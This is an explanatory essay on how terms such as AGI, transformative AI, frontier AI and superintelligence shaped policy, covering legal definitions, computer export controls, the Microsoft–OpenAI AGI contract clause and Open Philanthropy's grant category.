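# How the terms AGI, transformative AI, frontier AI and superintelligence affected AI policy and the framing of risk

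## What the terms mean and how a word can affect policy

The best-known terms for advanced artificial intelligence are artificial general intelligence, transformative AI, frontier AI, general-purpose AI and superintelligence. Writers often use them interchangeably, but each has a different criterion for which systems count. Over the past decade, several have spread from research papers to statutes, contracts, grant programmes and the names of government bodies. Some people think the choice of term influences which dangers officials examine and which projects get funding, while others think people settle on a policy first and then choose a term that suits it.

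### What each term measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The term describes AI by its ability compared with people's, but definitions differ in how much ability they require. Some require only decent performance on a broad range of tasks, some require the ability to do every task a person can do, and the definition used by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, requires the ability to do most economically valuable work. Superintelligence also describes ability, but it means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all fields.

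Transformative AI (TAI) is AI of any design whose effects on society rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow programs could qualify even if none of them resembled a mind, and an AGI that nobody deployed would not.

Frontier AI can mean either the most capable models at a given time or models capable enough to threaten public safety. A model that could help someone design a chemical weapon can still do so after better models are released, so it can meet the second definition after it stops meeting the first. Laws on frontier models are mostly about catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, and each law sets its own figures. Several of them identify the models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

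General-purpose AI (GPAI) is the European Union's legal term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not compare these models with people. The related term "foundation model" refers to a model that learns from broad data and that other developers can adapt to many uses.

The newest term, "Super Intelligence" (SI), does not indicate any level of capability. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order making it the executive branch's official name for all AI, however modest, in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The name was immediately confused with superintelligence. The summary of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis published the next day, writes the two words as one.

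Maas (2023), in *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them into four groups, based on the system's form, the technical route that leads to it, its effect on society, or particular critical capabilities. Some terms appear in more than one group, which shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. AGI has about twenty entries under form and three more under social effect. "Frontier model" appears under technical route, where one definition starts at 10^26 training operations and another at 2 × 10^24, a fifty-fold difference. It also appears under critical capabilities, where it is defined by dangerous capabilities regardless of the amount of computing. One definition of TAI requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, while another requires only that the AI go beyond a narrow task and fall short of superintelligence,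 which today's chatbots do.

Maas does not conclude that such terms are useless. "The environment" has no settled definition either, and environmental policy works well enough without one. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem when a regulator has to specify exactly which companies a rule applies to.

### How a word could change a policy

A word can affect policy through its associations. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people judge the same facts differently because of how they are described. The term AGI has conflicting associations. Maas points out that a name for a future machine can make its arrival sound inevitable and shift debate from whether anyone should build it to how everyone else should cope. But the term also strikes many officials as science fiction, which gives them a reason to put the subject off.

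Even a dry definition affects how people see a subject, because defining a term means choosing which feature matters. In one of Maas's examples, whoever defines "AI research" also settles which measures of achievement are used to compare countries, and so which country appears to be ahead.

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, examined whether AI researchers and policy writers define AI differently. They used a scheme from a standard textbook to classify definitions by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality, and whether the focus is thinking or behaviour. In a first survey of 98 researchers, 18 wrote a definition of AI, and 72% of those definitions emphasised technical function, such as accomplishing a specified task, over likeness to people. In a second survey, 86 researchers chose among four sample definitions, and 65%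 picked a functional one. By contrast, of 40 policy documents published by governments, companies and non-profit groups, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it, and 57% of the definitions in the rest compared AI with human thought or behaviour. A cruder measure showed a similar difference, with the word "human" appearing in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of the policy ones.

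Krafft and colleagues worried that policymakers who define AI by its likeness to humans may focus on future technology and miss present harm, because that definition fitted machines that did not exist in 2019. A functional definition covers the licence-plate reader that a police department already uses, which 80% of the researchers in the first survey were willing to call AI. The researchers themselves were more concerned about present problems, with 83% agreeing that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI and 42% agreeing that existential threats were.

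The gap in definitions looks real, although eighteen written answers is a small sample and the two people coding them initially agreed on only 56%. The claim that these definitions lead to neglected harms is a conjecture, because Krafft and colleagues did not check whether documents with human-likeness definitions made different recommendations from the others. The worry is also partly out of date, since chatbots in everyday use now fit many of the human-likeness definitions, and the two kinds of definition no longer clearly separate deployed systems from imagined ones.

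Framing effects can also be modest. Maas's companion review, *AI is Like…* (2023), cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law-and-order responses, but the majority was smaller in the virus group, which gave more weight to public-health-style measures.

A word can also affect policy without changing how anyone thinks, by setting a law's scope, the set of systems, firms or acts that its definitions cover. Whether a company has duties under the law depends on whether the definition covers its model. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, proposes six requirements for a legal definition. It should exclude cases that need no regulation, include cases that do, and be precise, understandable, practicable for a court to apply, and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett finds that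 flexibility is the only requirement that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" clearly meet. For example, a law about "AI" covers programs that play board games, which don't need regulation. And if AI means a system that achieves its goals, then a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians is not AI, even though the law should cover it.

Schuett advises keeping the term AI out of scope clauses altogether and naming the sources of risk instead: a technique such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physical action in the world. Krafft and colleagues instead recommend a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. They like this definition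 because it is broad enough to include licence-plate readers, whereas Schuett considers that sort of breadth a defect.

### When the definition misses the danger: computer exports

Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule fails to achieve its aim because it relies on a term or threshold that is a poor proxy for the danger. For instance, the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

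American export controls on fast computers are a fuller and closer example, because laws that set a threshold in training compute work in much the same way. The controls were meant to keep computing power with military uses away from countries such as Russia and China. Officials needed a measurable criterion, so they rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a certain figure. At the start of the 1990s computing boom, a machine counted as a "supercomputer" at 195 MTOPS. The Commerce Department raised that threshold in February 1994, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). In January 1996 it dropped the word "supercomputer" from the regulations and sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could now get machines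 of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and potential military buyers could get machines below 2,000. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the limit for the whole tier to 28,000.

Four months later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the system ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted five revisions of the controls since 1993. The larger problem was that buyers could link many ordinary, uncontrolled machines into a cluster, and clusters made of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Raising the limit would not have helped, because the rule applied to single machines and a foreign weapons programme depends on total computing power. Commerce's technical advisers had looked at three other ways to measure a computer, but none of them dealt with clusters. The controls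 may still have hindered such buyers, because officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records a further rise in the threshold, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, for countries such as China, India and Russia, and calls for a more thorough analysis to justify it. The new threshold was nearly a thousand times the old supercomputer threshold, though the comparison is rough because the two rules were built differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, American manufacturers complained that the restrictions only hurt American business and that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another formula, "adjusted peak performance", through the Federal Register's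 *Implementation of new formula for calculating computer performance* (2006).

Replacing "supercomputer" with "high performance computer" seems to have made no difference by itself. The figure and unit in the legal definition decided who needed a licence. The example is good evidence that legal definitions matter, but it does little to show that names do.

### Names on institutions and budgets

A word can also appear in the name of an office or budget line, where it suggests what the office or money is for. An office with "frontier" in its title has an obvious reason to hire specialists in the newest models, but it would have to explain spending money on software that screens benefit claims.

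*AI is Like…* presents the history of Soviet computing as a striking example of how words can affect policy. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Marxist-Leninist philosophers also rejected the analogy between man and machine. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with". The Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, and researchers turned to the "situational management" of large complex systems. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA ran a $1 billion programme from 1983 to 1993 to achieve "machines that think".

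The contrast is only limited evidence that the label affected the research. The label fell out of favour because of an ideological campaign, which could have redirected the research whatever the field was called. Officials' priorities mattered more than the terms they were willing to use, since ideology did not slow the early development of Soviet computers, which the state and the military prized.

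### The objection that words follow beliefs

Throughout the debate about AI, people may choose terms that fit what they already expect, talking about AGI if they think machines will overtake human thought and about software if they don't. If so, a government that changed its terms would keep the same policy.

Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) provides the best material for this objection, although it is about prediction and says little about terminology. It divides the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI could soon reach AGI and so transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will meet such expectations. Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps differ over three questions that technical expertise cannot settle: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and anyone could tell if it had arrived, over what period it makes sense to predict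 technology, and whether innovations will outpace, keep up with or fall behind the bottlenecks that hold progress back.

Their clearest case is the long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis. Kurzweil is the inventor who popularised the Singularity, a point at which technical progress becomes so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Modis is a forecaster whose early work supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in the history of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will flatten out. (S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis used one to predict that internet use would level off at around 72%, and in the United States it has since passed 90%.) A better definition of AGI would not resolve their disagreement.

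Fisher and Severini also describe something close to a natural experiment with vocabulary. Once the Singularity had acquired a religious air, many people who expected radical change distanced themselves from the movement's language but largely kept their assumptions, as one would expect if the assumptions came before the vocabulary. For example, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, keeps clear of the Singularity movement in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but still argues from the growth of computing power to a general, exponential and nearly uncontrollable advance of technology.

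People's interests could produce the same pattern. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some chief executives who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would shut out new competitors. If he is right, they chose their words after deciding what they wanted.

The objection is weak, though, when applied to legal scope. A legislator may write "frontier" into a bill out of pure conviction, but the statute then binds companies and officials who do not share that conviction, even after the legislator has left. Exporters had to follow the 195 MTOPS threshold regardless of how they defined a supercomputer.

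Fisher and Severini's conclusion also partly supports the opposite view. They argue that belief in AGI is self-reinforcing, because states and companies that think it inevitable will race to reach it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Such a belief probably needs a name in order to spread, but it is less clear that the name has to be "AGI". Finding out requires looking at the evidence case by case.

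### What evidence could decide

The natural place to start is with documents that show why someone chose a term, such as drafts, minutes, consultation papers and internal emails. The most useful ones date from the time of the choice and mention a rejected alternative. They can be hard to interpret. For example, a memo that recommends a word because it will reassure investors shows that the interest came before the word, but it also shows that the memo's writer expected the word to have an effect.

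The next kind of evidence is a change in scope or spending that comes after the new wording and matches what the wording would predict. Rising budgets are weak evidence, because AI funding has risen whatever term was in use. It is much stronger evidence if a funder drops a line of work because it no longer fits the new term. For statutes, the check is nearly mechanical, since one can take a list of models or companies and compare which ones the old and new wording cover.

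The hardest comparison to find is between two similar bodies that faced the same technology at the same time but used different words. If both imposed the same duties on the same companies, the choice of word had little effect. Such pairs rarely differ only in the word. The countries behind the Soviet and American programmes, for example, differed in nearly everything else as well. Survey experiments on wording hold the facts constant, but they measure respondents' opinions rather than ministries' decisions.

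The American renaming of September 2026 comes closer than most cases to isolating the effect of a word on policy. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies had to change what they call the technology and that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. Dickey notes that existing legal definitions stayed the same in the meantime. A shift in spending or enforcement during that gap could not come from a change in legal scope, so the new name would be a plausible cause. But a president who renames a technology probably has other plans for it too, and those plans could change spending whatever the technology is called.

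## AGI as a company goal, a contract term and a pitch to investors

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Laboratories have also raised billions of dollars with AGI as their stated goal. The people who popularised the term in the 2000s simply wanted a name for research into broadly capable machines, at a time when most AI could do only one task.

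### From a research label to a company goal

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that could rival the human brain and do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, the term distinguished these machines from expert systems, the rule-following programs that dominated AI research and worked only in narrow fields.

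jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, instead dates it to 2002 and credits the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. Gubrud used it first, but Goertzel and Legg made it catch on. Goertzel needed a title for a book, a banner for a small community of researchers, and a way to set their work apart from "narrow" AI such as backgammon programs. His definition was demanding. An AGI would solve a variety of complex problems, learn to solve new ones, and have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control.

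Later definitions mostly dropped self-understanding. In 2008 Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which doesn't specify how the agent works internally. Other researchers avoided "AGI" and wrote about "human-level AI". One of them, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

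Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its aim, and is now its "Chief AGI Scientist". When OpenAI's founders announced their non-profit laboratory in December 2015, they wrote about the benefits and dangers of "human-level AI". OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, made AGI the official term. It states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is closer to Nilsson's employment test than to Goertzel's definition, because it depends on performance at work and does not require self-understanding or an inner life.

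### The clause in the Microsoft agreements

OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power, and its leaders thought that building a product to earn it would distract them. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" in return. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened to this condition.

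The 36-page contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) that the contract copied the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word. OpenAI alone could decide when it had met that definition, according to Fortune (2025).

Accounts differ on why Microsoft accepted these terms. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing sources who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse. Both could be true of different executives, and both accounts appeared only after the clause had become a problem.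 If the first is right, the term's association with science fiction may have helped OpenAI win a valuable concession with little resistance. But a plain description of AGI, such as "machines that do most paid work better than people", would probably have sounded just as remote in 2019.

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in 2023 and reportedly added a financial condition for AGI. The Information described it in a December 2024 report, quoted by Willison, that drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The condition fits OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped investors' earnings. Once the technology could generate enough profit to pay them everything they were owed, they would have no further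 claim on it.

This led to the popular story that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit, which is also how AI Now describes the agreement. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* gives a more plausible version, in which the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also meet the profit requirement. Futurism calls this threshold "sufficient AGI" and puts the sum at roughly $92 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 contain the same number as a target for its return, but that doesn't establish what the contract required.

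The systems only had to be capable of generating $100 billion in profits, not to have earned it already, so the test as written was easier to pass than popular accounts suggest. But OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would have had trouble convincing Microsoft that its systems could earn that much.

By 2025 the clause was causing tension between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could beat an advanced human programmer, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement that requires an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

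The new agreement reduced what Microsoft would lose if AGI were declared. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It still stood to lose its exclusivity, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which was about 20%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

| Microsoft's right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
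|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, with or without AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusive licence, and exclusive sale of access to the models through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever the technology can do |

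The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI but did not make the question clearer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. Its *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it when they appeared together on a podcast at about that time.

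The agreement used a measurable standard, computing power, in only one place. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to computing-power thresholds. The companies set these well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September 2026 that AGI was no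 longer tied to a contractual trigger.

The AGI clause was never triggered. While it lasted, it gave OpenAI bargaining power, because Microsoft had to take seriously the chance that OpenAI would declare it had achieved AGI. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI gained from this, because the 2025 and 2026 agreements settled many other things at once, including Microsoft's 27% stake and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

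The clause would have worked the same way if the contract had used the term "human-level AI" with the same definition. American export controls on computers likewise depended on the number in the regulation rather than the word "supercomputer". But officials could calculate a computer's theoretical speed, whereas nobody knew how to measure whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Reuters notes that it is unclear which people the system has to outperform, that many jobs have no obvious economic value, and that legal or ethical restrictions might keep a capable system from doing the work yet.

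Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters. Vague early contracts led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and the industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as wind speed at a given place. Microsoft and OpenAI similarly solved their problem by replacing the AGI trigger with dates.

### AGI and later investors

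In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion later. The later payment may depend in part on AGI. While the companies were still negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the second payment would require OpenAI to either reach an AGI milestone or pursue a stock market listing.

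GeekWire then found in the regulatory filings that Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them if there is a listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is redacted. The obligation lapses if neither happens by the end of 2028.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire takes this as a sign that the hidden milestone is something other than AGI. But his statement could be true even if the milestone is AGI, because Amazon's payment would start at the milestone, whereas Microsoft's old rights stopped at AGI.

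Amazon had ordinary reasons to invest, whatever the milestone is. On the same day, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use large numbers of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft also expected a financial return. These documents are good evidence that investors accepted the term AGI in their contracts, but they do not show that investors paid more because of it.

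Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, offers a rough comparison with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI, which he finds too "religious" and too "sci-fi", and prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". Anthropic still attracted large investments, including a first $4 billion from Amazon in 2023 and $5 billion from Microsoft in 2025. But Amodei's picture of the future is at least as ambitious as OpenAI's. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, making scientific leaps. Such promises may attract investors whether or not they use the term AGI.

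### One system, several verdicts

Google DeepMind kept the term AGI but divided it into levels, which its researchers first published in 2023. They rated how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Systems at the lowest level of AGI, "Emerging AGI", match or somewhat outperform an unskilled person. Those at the next level, "Competent AGI", perform at least as well as the median skilled adult across most cognitive tasks, and those at higher levels outperform 90%, 99% and finally all skilled adults. The researchers placed the chatbots of 2023 at the first level and thought the second was nearest to what most people had meant by AGI. They graded autonomy on a separate scale and did not require it, so a highly capable system that only acted when asked could count as AGI. OpenAI's Charter would exclude such a system because it requires AGI to be "highly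 autonomous".

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how widely such definitions can differ on whether the same system is AGI. The paper takes the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several published approaches using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

If AGI means good performance on many tasks, the claim holds. It fails on DeepMind's scale, where the leading language models were still at "Emerging AGI". A proposal by 33 authors, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities, requires the versatility of a well-educated adult. The models failed that test because, despite their strong knowledge, they had serious deficits in basic abilities such as storing long-term memories. They also failed by the standard of the researcher François Chollet, who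 defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He tests it with visual puzzles that people find easy, and the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set. Judging the claim by economic definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, would require evidence of how much human labour the systems could replace.

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and newer models are much more capable than the ones in the exercise. Still, better models would not necessarily end the disagreement, because the tests measure different things. A model could do most office work well but need far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar game.

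Aguilera Briones concludes that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should also ask who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who can revise it. The original Microsoft clause does badly on these questions because OpenAI wrote the definition, would have judged whether its own system met it and stood to gain if it did.

### Second thoughts at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, has come to think that the term AGI misled the field. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the term had arisen as a reaction to narrow AI, and that it "overshot the target". Researchers found that training a model on more text improved it at nearly everything, so they began to imagine a finished system that could do every job from the start. Sutskever said that a human is not an AGI by that standard, because people lack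 a huge amount of knowledge and learn what they need as they go. His objection also matters for risk, because a system that learns on the job could become dangerous after its release, and tests done before release might miss the danger.

In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because companies and individuals defined it differently and because what mattered was the continuing growth in what models could do. Nadella had earlier dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real benchmark.

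Nadella and Altman both led companies with a financial stake in the definition of AGI, so their remarks might have been partly tactical. Nadella had an obvious interest in a very demanding definition, since Microsoft would lose rights if OpenAI met it. Altman's interest is less clear. He used the term loosely even while the clause was in force, saying on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. The remark had no contractual effect, presumably because nobody treated it as a formal declaration. He has also begun to talk more about superintelligence.

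Brockman used the term AGI more freely once the clause was gone. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, complained that OpenAI was using AGI as a marketing term and that the announcement would make people expect the world to change overnight. The essay on jasmi.news had predicted something similar, with a company declaring AGI, people arguing online about whether it counts, and the outside world looking the same as the day before.

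### Critics of the goal, and a reply

AI Now objects that companies can use AGI as a sales pitch without ever having to deliver it. As long as AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for larger data centres, and the faults of current products seem temporary. AGI also seems inevitable, because if one company fails to build it, another will. AI Now argues that governments can then use the race to AGI as an excuse for inaction, even though AI systems already affect people's lives.

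AI Now's best example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who has played down AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change and that advanced AI has a better chance. This kind of argument could excuse almost any harm, because the promised benefit is enormous and nobody has to explain how it will come about. AI Now says that earlier promises of technological fixes at least had to include some account of how the technology would work.

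AI Now also cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey was reasonable evidence at the time, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger systems that have appeared since. The Schmidt example does not depend on the survey, because the argument would be a poor reason to ignore present harms even if AGI were close.

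It is less clear that the term AGI itself causes the harm, because two of AI Now's examples suggest that grand promises can raise money without it. AI Now compares the pursuit of AGI with DARPA's "machines that think" programme, which it calls a failure. That programme was funded because of hopes for new weapons and fear of Japanese competition, years before anyone used the term AGI. AI Now also counts Amodei's "geniuses" as part of the same sales pitch, although he avoids the term.

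In their 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus, so that researchers who want quite different things appear to be working towards one goal. They also think it encourages bad science, because a vague goal makes it hard to design an experiment that could show failure. In their view, people who expect a general system to be good for everything can also put off deciding what it is for and whom it should serve. They want researchers to choose specific goals and accept that many different goals are worthwhile. The Microsoft clause fits their point about consensus, since the two companies worked together for years towards something that their chief executives defined differently.

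Defenders of the term can reply that it at least tells the public what the companies are trying to do. The Charter's definition is remarkable for a company to publish because it describes machines that outperform people at most of the work they are paid for. If OpenAI had said only that it made "AI products", workers and legislators would have had less reason to ask what happens if it succeeds. The jasmi.news essay, which is sceptical of AGI as a milestone, makes the related point that some critics are so afraid of spreading hype that they have stopped trying to anticipate how the technology could change society.

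Outsiders can also try to hold a company to its public goal. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of breaching a charitable trust, in part by violating its mission. The Information reported that AGI was central to his claims because it is part of that mission. He asked for damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman's removal from the board. OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control the company.

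The trial did not show that the term AGI could bind OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that the case was about broken promises, and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. The lawsuit did help outsiders by making the 2019 contract and Microsoft's $92 billion target public.

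The reply also depends on the company sticking to a definition. In 2025 Altman described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. That is a much lower standard than outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and Brockman's "spiritual concept" sets no standard. Outsiders can still hold OpenAI to the Charter's wording, but this is much harder when its leaders keep redefining the goal.

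## Transformative AI as a category for philanthropic grants

AI companies raised money by promising to build AGI, but Open Philanthropy, one of the largest charitable funders of work on AI's dangers, preferred the term "transformative AI". It started working on AI in 2015 and introduced the term in May 2016. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave away the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

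### Defining AI by its effects

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, had to decide how AI compared with the other causes the organization could support. He judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply, and he was willing to back work that would probably fail if success would matter enough. So he started from the most significant developments in history and asked whether AI could lead to anything as large. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

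This definition let Karnofsky set aside questions that make no difference to AI's impact, such as whether a machine could have human-like emotions. It also covered systems that lack many human abilities. An AI that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would fall short of AGI, but it might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought the risks of such a system could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention.

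Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then causes such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of all wages, at about the cost of a human worker. Finally, it would qualify if it were itself the main cause of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Karnofsky admitted that even this version was "far from precise".

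He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The category's breadth mattered to this forecast, because many paths could lead to transformative AI and some would not require copying most of what the human brain does. He gave little weight to surveys of experts, who seemed to be answering off the cuff, and relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were also his friends. One of them was Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, later wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the forecast felt very bold in 2016 and now looks accurate or even conservative.

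Most people who came across Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it, according to Luke Muehlhauser's June 2019 clarification, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. Muehlhauser, who worked on the funder's AI grants, thought the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution" was partly to blame, because it sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the two world wars, or the "second and third industrial revolutions" that the popular phrase implies. AI could therefore match either of those later two revolutions and still not be transformative in Open Philanthropy's sense.

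### Measuring the change by economic growth

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report in 2020 on when transformative AI might arrive. She defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

A tenfold increase in the growth rate, from 3% a year (close to the recent rate for the world economy) to 30%, would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to about 2.6. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where r is the yearly growth rate. After a decade, an economy growing at 3% would be about a third larger than at the start, while one growing at 30% would be nearly fourteen times as large.

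One objection is that growth is a poor measure of what the funder feared. If AI killed everyone, the economy would not grow at all, and if AI helped a dictator stay in power for good, growth might hardly change. Cotra addresses this with the condition about profitable use, which bases the definition on what the software could do. Software capable of producing 30% growth would count even if it caused a catastrophe first. This works well for extinction, since a system that could defeat humanity could probably also do a great deal of useful work. It works less well for political harm, because a surveillance system that entrenched a dictatorship but had no other use might meet Karnofsky's definition but would not meet Cotra's.

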